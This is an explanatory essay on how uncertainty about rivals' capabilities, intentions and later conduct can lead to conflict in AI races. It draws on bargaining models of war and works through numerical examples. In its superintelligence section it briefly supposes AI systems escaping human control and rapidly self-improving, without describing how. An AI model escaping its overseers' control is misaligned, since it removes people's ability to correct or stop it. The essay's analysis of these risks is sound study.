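# Uncertainty about Capabilities and Intentions in AI Races

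## What rivals do not know and what they cannot promise

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, usually because each expects the winner to gain money, security or power over the others. Their leaders decide how fast to go, how much to spend on safety and whether to interfere with a rival, though they may know little about what the rival's systems can do or what it wants. Even if they knew both, they might have no reason to believe its promises about how it would act once it was stronger. Most of the relevant theory comes from political scientists who study why wars happen.

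The Chinese company Huawei runs an AI data centre near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, that outsiders can monitor by satellite. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit) and that its computers draw 170 megawatts. It expects these figures to reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts by early 2028. Epoch AI based its estimates on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what its analysts know about Huawei's chips. In August 2026 it judged that one building was running because the structure was complete and streaks of colour in the image indicated that some cooling fans were turning.

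An American official who studies these pictures, or a Chinese official who studies pictures of an American site, gets a fair idea of the rival's compute, meaning the computing power available to train and run AI models. But the pictures don't show what the systems inside will be able to do, because that also depends on data and code, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They may not reveal what the rival wants the systems for, either. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, another contributor to that volume, doubts that outward signs alone could separate civilian from military work. The official also doesn't know what the rival will do with its advantage if it pulls ahead. A spy with a complete set of documents could answer the questions about capability and purpose,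 but it is much less clear that a spy could answer the one about later conduct, for a reason that goes back to a puzzle about war.

### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked how leaders who properly weigh the costs of war could still end up fighting. He set aside two familiar explanations, that leaders are irrational and that they gain from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought both mattered in practice.

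Fighting is destructive, so whatever settlement ends a war, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and keep what they spent and lost. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what kept the two sides from a deal they would both have preferred, not just show that war looked attractive to somebody. Fearon found that several stock explanations fail this test. For instance, the absence of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but it does not by itself explain why a state would fight for what it could have got by bargaining.

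Some numbers help. Two states dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. For either state, then, fighting is worth half of 100 minus 10, which is 40. State A prefers any share above 40 to war. State B does too, so A can take up to 60 before B would rather fight. Every split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting. This set of peaceful deals is the bargaining range. (Fearon's own example has a cost of 20 each, which gives a range from 30 to 70.)

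In general, set the value of the prize at 1, let *p* be the probability that A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the costs, and changing *p* shifts the range without making it wider or narrower. If A would win four times out of five, the range in the example runs from 70 to 90. A strong state can expect a better deal than a weak one, but an imbalance of power does not by itself give either a reason to fight.

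The costs of war matter relative to the prize. If the prize rises to 1,000 and war still costs each side 10, the range shrinks to the splits between 490 and 510, only 2 percent of the prize. A deal still exists, but a small misjudgement is enough to miss it. Some writers expect advanced AI to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A government that believed this would see its own independence as the prize, and might consider the losses from an ordinary war small by comparison. The much greater losses from a nuclear war would widen the range again.

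Fearon needed three assumptions to show that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to war. First, each side has some true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, so they like half the prize for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Third, the prize is divisible. He considered the first two assumptions mild, though he allowed that Hitler may have violated the second. The third needs more discussion.

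### Why the deal can fail

One of Fearon's two main answers is private information, meaning something one side knows about its own strength or aims that the other side does not. In the example of the prize of 100, suppose each state's private information leads it to put its chance of winning at 75 per cent. Each then values war at 65, and no division of 100 gives 65 to both. With these numbers, no bargaining range remains once both sides rate their chances above 60 per cent.

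A state's secret may also be its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses of war. Two governments can agree on who would win and still go to war because one unknowingly demands more than the other will accept. The next section covers a model of how far a state should push an opponent whose resolve it doesn't know.

Ignorance alone explains little about why rivals fight, because both sides could share what they know and would gain from avoiding a war that neither wants. Fearon argues that each side also wants the better end of the deal, which gives it a motive to exaggerate. Sometimes it has a motive to hide its strength instead, since a plan of attack is less useful once the enemy has read it. Both motives make a state's statements less credible. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against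 Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a Russia unwilling to fight would have blustered too. A minister who announces an AI breakthrough today has the same trouble convincing a foreign audience.

Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a fair gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither could rely on the agreement. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate later. Decisive strategic advantage creates the same problem. The prospect of future dealings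 normally keeps states honest, but it does little to restrain a rival whose dominance is permanent.

Nobody in the gunslinger story is hiding anything. Fearon deliberately set up his commitment problems so that the parties understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, which means the distrust comes from the situation. In the version that matters most for AI races, both sides can see that power is about to shift, and the side that will be stronger cannot bind itself in advance. This version is discussed in a later section.

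Better information can even make war more likely. Powell (2006) argues this in *War as a Commitment Problem*, using the 1930s as an example. The British government was deeply unsure about Hitler's aims for years, and it made concessions during that time. It went to war after it became more confident that it understood him and that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. If wars came only from ignorance, we would expect the opposite order.

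Fearon's third explanation for war is a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne with two claimants. He accepted this as logically possible but gave it little weight. Most disputes involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can be compensated on another. Otherwise, the parties can take turns or draw lots; he notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He suspected that when governments reject such arrangements, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

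Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If the prize of 100 cannot be split, the two states could toss a coin for it. The toss is worth 50 to each, while a war with the same odds is worth 40, so both should agree to the toss. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still fight a war worth 40, so it has a reason to break the agreement. First place in a race to a decisive advantage looks indivisible too, since two rivals cannot both dominate each other. On Powell's argument, they could still agree to share what the winner gains, but they have no reason to think the winner would share it.

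### Capabilities, intentions and later conduct

What a rival wants today and what its models can do today are both facts about the present. Its intentions may be harder to find out, but uncertainty about either is an information problem in Fearon's terms, not a commitment problem. The distinction that writers on rivalry commonly draw between capabilities and intentions therefore does not match his.

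Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes the content of a state's goals from their intensity. Content is how far the state's preferred outcome is from the other side's, and intensity is how badly it wants any given part of what is in dispute. Intensity is roughly what the bargaining literature calls resolve. A rival that wants very little can be easy to live with even if it wants that little fiercely. Intention uncertainty covers both content and intensity, as well as how the rival currently plans to use an advantage.

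Later conduct is different because rivals have two reasons to doubt promises about it. The first is that people and governments change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, calls this the type shift problem: a rival may believe that American leaders mean well and still doubt that their successors will, or that anyone's good intentions would survive gaining overwhelming power. Fearon's reason is narrower and applies even if nobody changes. Suppose a state openly wants somewhat more influence over a neighbouring region but is too weak to press for it. Once it is strong enough, it will press, so its earlier promise to hold back is worthless even though it has neither lied about its aims nor changed them.

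| Question about the rival | Name used here | Kind of problem | Would full knowledge today settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can its AI systems, or the forces built on them, do now or soon? | Capability uncertainty | Information | Yes |
| What does it want, what would it pay, and how does it now mean to use an advantage? | Intention uncertainty | Information | Yes |
| Will it keep a deal once it is stronger? | Commitment problem | Commitment | No, if breaking the deal would then pay |

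The condition in the last cell matters because a commitment problem requires a temptation to break one's word. If a rival's aims are lasting and so modest that it would gain nothing from breaking its word, then learning about those aims also removes the fear. According to Patell and Guest, the problem is informational if convincing evidence of American motives would be enough to prevent an attack, but if an incentive to renege remains, someone has to change that incentive.

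The table also helps in judging proposals. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), when states misjudge each other's progress. She would accept a faster race if governments could follow it through published test results and the size of training runs. Such monitoring would plausibly reduce uncertainty about capabilities, but it would not ease the commitment problem. An official who learns for certain that a rival will be dominant in two years may be more inclined to act than one who only suspects it.

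### Two races and two harms

The race among frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that build the most capable models, is distinct from the race between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places these two countries far ahead of all others.

The first of two harms is war or sabotage, in particular a preventive attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The likelihood of such an attack is disputed. Fearon, in his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would probably not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would need an enormous number of untested things to go right at once, and a defender could disperse its weapons, build decoys or smuggle devices across a border. If he is right, the advantage to be gained is much smaller than talk of decisive advantage implies, and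 a preventive attack makes little sense. In the same book, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders' beliefs about the technology can start a war whether or not they are correct. Patell and Guest add that a real adversary would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether it would use it to destroy other states. This uncertainty makes reassurance easier, since it need only keep the adversary's fear below the point at which an attack seems worth the risk.

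The other harm is that companies neglect safety by testing less, weakening security and releasing models earlier. Brundage pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy allowing them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for months.

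Much of Fearon's reasoning about war also applies to AI races. If two laboratories both skip tests, neither gains on the other and both run a greater risk of disaster, so both should prefer a race in which both test carefully. An agreement to do so can fail because neither can see what the other is doing, or because each would gain by skipping tests once the other had slowed down. The analogy is imperfect because much of the damage from an unsafe system would fall on people outside the race. Two laboratories might therefore accept a level of risk that the public never would. This brings back an explanation of war that Fearon set aside, in which leaders take the gains while others suffer the harm.

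The race between companies in one country and the race between the United States and China differ most in who can enforce an agreement. A government can write a rule for its companies, send inspectors and punish any company that breaks it, so a laboratory that slows down under the rule does not have to rely on a competitor's word. No authority can do the same for the United States and China.

A government also cannot treat the race among its own companies as a purely domestic matter. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power, although a company had built it. The US government has since given them more grounds for that view through military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. A lead for one of these companies therefore looks to Beijing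 like a lead for the United States. A government that is able to slow its own laboratories may choose not to as long as it cannot count on other governments to do the same.

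## Conflict caused by uncertainty about capabilities

A state that is unsure how strong its rival is can't tell how little the rival will accept. The rival will probably accept a generous offer, but the state may then give away more than it had to. With a smaller offer, the state keeps more if the rival accepts, but the rival might fight instead. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off, and the state's best offer often carries some risk of war.

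### A worked example

Suppose State A and State B dispute a prize worth 1. A war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, so the winner would get 0.8 and the loser nothing. A weak B would win with probability 0.3, which makes war worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to it. A strong B would win with probability 0.7, which makes war worth 0.56. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A does not. A makes a single offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting. If B rejects the offer, there is war.

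The only offers that make sense for A are 0.24, the least a weak B will accept, and 0.56, the least a strong B will accept. A strong B would reject anything in between, and a weak B would have accepted 0.24.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | B accepts and A keeps 0.76 | B fights and A can expect 0.24 |
| 0.56 | B accepts and A keeps 0.44 | B accepts and A keeps 0.44 |

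Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B is strong. The high offer leaves A with 0.44 for certain. The low offer gives A an average of 0.76 × (1 − *q*) + 0.24 × *q*, or 0.76 − 0.52*q*, which is more than 0.44 whenever *q* is below 0.32 ÷ 0.52, or about 62 per cent. So A does better on average with the low offer even if it thinks B is somewhat more likely to be strong than weak. A weak B accepts the low offer and a strong B rejects it, so when *q* is below this threshold, war occurs exactly when B is strong.

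Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) gives the general formula. The threshold is the gap between the two offers, divided by that gap plus the total cost of war (here 0.32 divided by 0.32 + 0.20). It is lower when war is more destructive. If fighting would destroy half the prize, A would gamble only when *q* was below 29 per cent. The threshold also drops to 29 per cent if war still destroys a fifth of the prize but B's two possible strengths are closer together, with B winning 45 or 55 per cent of the time. Information that narrows the range of B's possible strengths can therefore help, even if it doesn't reveal exactly how strong B is.

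If A learns B's strength, it offers 0.24 to a weak B or 0.56 to a strong one, B accepts, and there is no war. With *q* at 30 per cent, A's average result rises from about 0.60 to 0.66, because A no longer faces a 30 per cent chance of losing 0.2 in a war. B gains nothing, because A makes the only offer and never offers more than it has to. If *q* were above 62 per cent, the disclosure would leave a weak B worse off, because an uninformed A would have offered it 0.56.

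A war of this kind can start without a mistake. In *Causes of War*, a lecture for students, Slantchev (2005) distinguishes misjudging an opponent from deliberately running a risk. A may estimate the odds correctly, take a sensible risk and still end up at war, and better analysis of the same evidence would not have prevented it.

In this model, uncertainty can lead to war when B knows something that A doesn't, but not when both sides are equally uncertain. Suppose neither A nor B knows whether B's new weapons work, and both put the chance at 50 per cent. War is then worth 0.40 to B, so A offers 0.40 and B accepts. Similarly, governments may be quite unsure how their own untested AI systems would perform in a war, but if their rivals are equally unsure, this gives neither side a reason to fight.

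### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

Suppose A believed whatever B told it. A strong B would announce its strength and receive 0.56. A weak B would make the same announcement, because it would get 0.56 instead of 0.24. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the offer it would have made anyway. Fearon proved more generally that if statements do not themselves affect either side's payoff, letting B speak first does not change the risk of war, unless A chooses among its demands at random.

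States also stage displays to exaggerate their capabilities. According to a well-known story, Soviet planes flew over a military parade, circled back beyond the horizon and flew over again so that foreign observers would count them twice.

A strong B, by contrast, needs evidence that a weak B could not produce, but producing it may weaken B. Suppose B's 70 per cent chance of winning depends on a secret way into A's military networks. If B demonstrates it, A's engineers close the gap, B's chance falls to 50 per cent, and A need offer only 0.40. B would do better to keep the secret, reject A's low offer and fight for 0.56. In this example, even a small loss of strength would make disclosure worse for B than fighting, because A never offers B more than B would expect to get by fighting. A rival with more bargaining power could claim part of what avoiding war saves, so it might accept some loss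 of strength.

If a rival could prove its capabilities without any disadvantage, A could take silence as a sign of weakness, since a strong rival would want to show its capabilities. When strong rivals also have reasons to stay silent, A can infer much less from silence.

A state can convince an opponent of its strength, but the ways of doing so are dangerous. A signal is informative only if a weaker state would hesitate to send it, and Fearon notes that acts which create a real risk of war, such as mobilising troops, easily meet this condition. Sometimes a state can prove its strength only by fighting. In an example of Slantchev's, a state could gain $2.5 billion by persuading its opponent that it is strong, and each battle costs a weak state $500 million but a strong one only $100 million. One battle isn't enough to prove strength, because a weak state would also spend $500 million to gain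 $2.5 billion. Bluffing stops being profitable only after five battles, so a strong state has to fight that many to prove its strength.

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay found that whether a mediator or a better negotiating procedure can solve this problem depends on what the states are unsure about. They examined every procedure in which either side remains free to reject the result and fight. If the states know the odds of victory and are unsure only about each other's costs, a mediator can propose a division that matches the odds. Both accept, because fighting would bring each side the same share on average, minus the costs.

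Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. A procedure that always keeps the peace must give a weak state as much, on average, as a strong one, or the weak state would behave as if it were strong. In the worked example, B must therefore get 0.56 whatever its strength, leaving 0.44 for A. But if A thinks the chance that B is strong is below 37.5 per cent, war is worth more than 0.44 to A, and no procedure can guarantee peace. Between 37.5 and 62 per cent, a mediator who always proposed 0.56 for B could keep the peace, although A would offer less and risk war if it made the offer itself. Fey and Ramsay add that a rich outsider could secure peace where no procedure can by paying the parties to settle, but when war would do little damage, the payment might have to be nearly as large as the prize.

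### Can both sides expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Two nations are mutually optimistic when both expect to do better by fighting than by settling. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argued that mutual optimism could not cause rational states to go to war.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose both initially plan to play with a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob agrees to play, he has at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can at best tie and she should decline with it. Bob should do the same. A willing opponent must then have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie and both should decline with that too. That leaves only the 6, which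 would tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so nobody ever plays. Similarly, a general who sees that the enemy is willing to fight should conclude that the enemy has good reasons, and become less confident.

The proof needs the strong assumption that either state can always choose a settlement instead of war, on terms that do not depend on how the two behave. Slantchev and Tarar object that this lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each side and the settlement gives one of them 0.80 and the other 0.20. The state with 0.20 wants war, but under the assumption its opponent can prevent it by choosing the settlement. The objection is a good one, because a government cannot stop an invasion by choosing to negotiate, the way Alice can avoid a bet by refusing to play dice.

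Fey and Ramsay objected that war occurs in models like the worked example only because A cannot make a new offer after B rejects the first. Once B rejects the low offer, A knows that B is strong. War is now worth 0.24 to A, while offering B 0.56 would leave A with 0.44, so A would rather raise its offer than fight. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A could always prevent war by making another offer, B's refusals would carry no threat and A would never have to concede anything. They also show that when B may have any of three strengths, A can remain optimistic after a refusal and make another offer that is too low.

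Part of the dispute is over what "mutual optimism" means. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough of facing a weak rival to make the low offer, and on that definition war occurs in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer that this is optimism about whether B will accept the offer, not about winning. In bargaining models, they reserve the term for cases in which the two sides' values for war add up to more than the prize. The worked example can produce cases that meet this definition and cases that don't. If A puts the chance of a strong B at 30 per cent, it values war at 0.46 and a strong B values it at 0.56, so no division can satisfy both. At 50 per cent, A values war at only 0.40, so some divisions are better than war for both, yet A still makes the low offer and a strong B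 still fights. War can therefore occur without two overconfident governments, provided that one knows its own strength and the other finds the low offer worth the risk.

*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) offers a different defence of the claim that mutual optimism can cause war. A state may attack because it has good news about its strength or because it cares enough about the issue to fight against the odds. Its opponent cannot tell which, so the attack need not make the opponent less confident. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials were not confident of winning and chose war out of resolve.

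Another model, from *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019), is closer to the situation with AI because it involves an unproven military technology. The paper's examples include poison gas, early tanks and drones. Each of two countries is equally likely to have an offensive use for the technology, a defence against it, or neither, and only the country itself knows which. If they stay at peace, each gets half the prize. Either can start a war, which does a small amount of harm to both. A country with the offensive use has a 90 per cent chance of beating a country with neither, but only a 30 per cent chance of beating one with the defence. In any other war, the two sides are equally likely to win.

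Before considering what the other will do, a country with either the offensive use or the defence expects to win about 57 per cent of the time, but only countries with the offensive use start wars. A country with the defence expects to win more often than not only because its opponent might have the offensive use, and such an opponent would start the war anyway. Against any other opponent, it would be suffering the losses of war for an even chance of winning. Two countries with defences therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic, while an unprepared country can find itself in a war it expects to lose.

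### What rivals can see of each other's AI

The same bargaining problem arises if one government demands that another restrict its AI programme, or give way in a territorial dispute, and both know that AI might affect who would win a war. The first government will demand more if it believes its rival's systems are weaker.

Outsiders can estimate an AI programme's buildings, power and chips, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site, but they cannot easily see its algorithms. A company's public models set only a lower bound on its capabilities, because it may have stronger models that it has not released. Military uses are also hard to see, since a model that looks for software flaws can run in the same building whether the purpose is to repair or exploit them. In the worked example, counting chips may help A narrow the range of possible strengths, but A still won't know which rival it faces.

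Even with complete disclosure, the two governments might have different expectations. Fearon notes that military analysts with identical information can disagree because war is too complicated for them to reason through perfectly. He does not consider this a fully rational explanation of war, but the explanation is plausible for a technology that has rarely been used in battle. The two governments could read the same test results and still disagree about how much a model would strengthen an army.

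The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Delaney expects secrecy about algorithms and capabilities to matter more as developers keep their most advanced models in-house for longer. Such secrecy makes it harder for rivals to negotiate from a shared view of who is stronger. Other things being equal, war would therefore probably be less likely if rivals had more common knowledge about the most advanced systems, meaning that both sides know the facts and each knows the other knows them.

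Delaney thinks that well-placed spies could give a state a fairly accurate picture of its rival's programme. In the worked example, a spy who told A the truth about B would be enough to prevent the war. But when both sides have secrets, informing only one of them can cause a war. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the two countries with defences would otherwise stay at peace. Suppose a spy tells the first exactly what kind of rival it faces, and the second knows that the first has this information. The second reasons that an opponent with the offensive use would now see the defence and hold back. Because it can no longer count on such an opponent to start the war, it attacks in the hope that it is facing one.

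Partial information about a rival can also embolden a state. Suppose A puts the chance of a strong B at 70 per cent, so it makes the safe offer of 0.56 and there is no war. Then A learns that B has fewer chips than expected and lowers its estimate to 50 per cent. A now expects 0.50 from the low offer and 0.44 from the safe one, so it makes the low offer and accepts a 50 per cent chance of war. The partial information created a risk of war that certainty about B's strength would have removed.

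Delaney acknowledges that a state that learns more about its rival's AI development may become more worried and more inclined to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives some support to this. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief may make preventive war less likely, though it also leads them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. The risk of war would be greater if a state could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Even if the state were certain of its rival's current capabilities, it would fear those the rival was about to gain.

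## Conflict caused by a foreseen shift in power

Fear of a rising state's future power can lead to war even between states that have no secrets from each other, because the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use that power once it has it. This is known as the commitment problem. Powell worked out how far and how fast power has to shift before the declining state prefers to fight while its chances are still good.

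### A deal that will not last

Suppose a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, are dividing a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. War destroys 20 per cent of the value, and a war this year decides who gets both prizes. D would win it with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 to D.

If D keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. Next year R will offer D only what D could get by fighting. Let *q* here be D's chance of winning next year. War will then be worth 0.8*q* to D, so D can expect at most 1 + 0.8*q* from peace. It attacks if this is less than 1.12, that is, if *q* is below 0.15.

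When *q* = 0.10, D expects 1.08 from peace and 1.12 from war, so it attacks. R expects 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 from the war, and together they get 1.60 out of a possible 2. Both would do better if R gave D all of this year's prize and 0.3 of next year's, which would leave D with 1.30 and R with 0.70. R would agree to this now, but D knows that next year it could get only 0.08 by fighting, so R would then give it only 0.08. If D could have relied on getting just 0.04 more, they would have avoided a war that destroys 0.40.

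D's forecast is correct here, so better intelligence would not have kept the peace. But if D had wrongly expected an even chance of winning next year, it would have valued peace at 1.40 and held back.

The threshold depends on how much of the future is at stake and who sets the terms then. If D could still set the terms next year, it would also keep the 0.2 saved by avoiding war. Peace would then be worth at least 1.20, which is better than fighting whatever *q* is. Over a longer period, though, one year's prize does little to compensate D for a permanent loss of power. In the table, D's chance of winning starts at 70 per cent, drops once after the first year and then stays constant.

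| Length of the contest | If R sets the terms after the shift | If D sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | War if D's chance drops below 15% | No war |
| 10 years | War if it drops below 64% | War if it drops below 39% |
| 100 years | War if it drops below 69% | War if it drops below 44% |

### Powell's general condition

Powell's condition assumes that the declining state gets the best terms it could hope for, so if the condition holds, no bargaining procedure can prevent war. Let *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) be what R could secure by fighting in year *t*, counting all later years, and let *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) be the same for D. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream of yearly prizes, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight both states give to next year relative to this one.

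To prevent an attack, R has to offer D at least *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*). It can hand over the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. From next year it will be able to fight for *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*+1), so D won't believe a promise that leaves R with less than that. D can therefore count on at most 1 + δ[*B* − *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*+1)], and it attacks if fighting now is worth more. Rearranged, the condition for war is:

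δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*+1) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*)]

The left side is how much R's power grows over one year, measured by what R could take by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together save by not fighting. War follows if R's power grows by more than the surplus.

If both states are very patient, the condition reduces to (1 − *d*)Δ > *d*, where *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the rise in R's chance of winning. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, R's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to meet the condition. If war would destroy half the prize or more, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory is not enough.

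Powell found the same mechanism in the temptation to strike first and in disputes over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to attack, so waiting shifts power to the opponent. If war destroys 20 per cent of what is in dispute, no peaceful division is safe once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it strikes first than when its opponent does. When the dispute is over a source of strength, a state can concede small pieces peacefully if each changes the odds only slightly. It may fight over a single piece, such as a mountain pass, that would change the odds by 25 points at once. A government deciding whether to let a rival buy advanced chips faces a similar question about how much each concession adds to the rival's power.

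He also describes how a state may attack even without a shift in power, because it expects an endless arms race to cost more than a war that would end it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. An AI race could create the same incentive if states had to keep spending more just to keep level.

Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that gradual shifts can also cause war if they go on for long enough. Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so it can miss a decline that builds up. Suppose D and R face 40 yearly prizes, and D's chance of winning a war falls by 5 points a year, from 70 per cent to 10 per cent, where it stays. Fighting at the start is worth 0.56 × 40 = 22.4 to D. In peace, R could give D at most the whole prize for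 the first 12 years. After that, R would be strong enough to insist on 0.72 a year, leaving D at most 0.28 for each of the remaining 28 years. D's total from peace is therefore at most about 19.8, so D fights at the start. A single drop of 5 points would not cause war if D could still set the terms afterwards.

### What a decisive advantage would change

A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case of such a shift. If R gained one, D's chance of winning would fall to roughly zero and stay there, because by definition R could keep its position. Ordinary economic growth, by contrast, changes the odds over decades and leaves the weaker side some ability to resist.

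Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists four advantages that believers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) expect it to give a state: weapons and cyberattacks that others cannot stop, a defense against even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. The nuclear defense would matter most for the bargaining problem because it would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which now makes attacking a nuclear power dangerous.

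D would not know for certain that R was about to gain such an advantage, but it might attack anyway. Suppose D believes that R will either gain one next year, leaving D with no chance of winning, or fail, leaving D with a 70 per cent chance. If only two prizes are at stake and R sets the terms afterwards, D does better by attacking if it puts the probability of R's success above 79 per cent. With ten prizes at stake, the threshold falls to 9 per cent. The ten-prize case is the better comparison for a lasting advantage. There, a leaked test result that raised D's estimate from 5 per cent to 15 per cent could lead D to prefer attacking to peace, even if the result was accurate and D read it correctly.

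The 9 per cent figure depends on assumptions that make war attractive to D. D has a 70 per cent chance of winning, victory is permanent, and the fighting destroys only a fifth of the prize. An attack that merely delayed R's programme by a year would be worth much less. A nuclear war might destroy 90 per cent of the prize, and fighting would then be worth 0.7 to D over the ten years. D could get more than that from this year's prize alone, so it would keep the peace even if it were sure of being helpless afterwards. Attacking becomes more attractive if D can attempt sabotage with little to lose.

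### Bargaining over power itself

If a rising state's future strength is the problem, it could offer to give some of that strength up. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) added this possibility to a two-period model like the one above. An offer in his model divides both the prize and the resources that determine each side's chance of winning in the next period. He proved that states which can bargain this way never fight, however large the shift would otherwise have been. In the worked example, R could give up enough weapons to keep D's chance next year at 15 per cent. D would not have to trust R, because R would be too weak to take more than they had agreed.

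States have made bargains of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would have overtaken Britain's, and Japan was expanding its own. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany went further and placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could inspect and fine them. The authority had no troops to enforce its decisions, but its oversight would have revealed any serious rearmament early. Chadefaux suspects that states restrain themselves more often than treaties record, because a state that foresees an alarmed reaction may quietly decide not to build up its forces. This is plausible but hard to check, since a state may also hold back to save money.

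Chadefaux's result requires that the rising state be able to give up the right amount of power, and he names several reasons why it might not be. One is know-how, since a government can't make its engineers forget a design the way it can scrap a battleship. He thinks this matters less than it seems because knowledge usually needs material resources to be useful, so a state could offset its superior knowledge by keeping less equipment. For AI, a state with better algorithms could agree to run fewer chips. But its algorithms would keep improving, so the permitted number of chips would have to keep falling.

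Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, also come in a single large step. A rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the rising state itself becomes vulnerable. If a decisive advantage depended on crossing one threshold, such as building AI that can rapidly improve itself, there might be no compromise that made both states feel safe.

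Power and prosperity can also be hard to separate. Chadefaux gives the example of China, which might refuse to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. In a version of his model where the prize is a source of strength, war becomes possible again if the two states value the future differently. The risk is greatest when the rising state cares mainly about the present and the declining state thinks far ahead, because the rising state will not make the large immediate concession that the declining state requires. Advanced AI is also a source of both power and prosperity, since the same chips can support drug research, commercial software and weapons.

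So AI does not fall clearly on either side of Chadefaux's result. Compute is the part of AI that states could most easily trade away, and a bargain over it could prevent a war if compute remained the main source of advantage. The model also assumes that each side sees exactly what the other has given up, which is hard to achieve with software.

### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues against this explanation of conflict because he expects the threat of nuclear retaliation to survive however much AI strengthens a state's economy or army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power. In Fearon's account, nuclear weapons changed conflict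 between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

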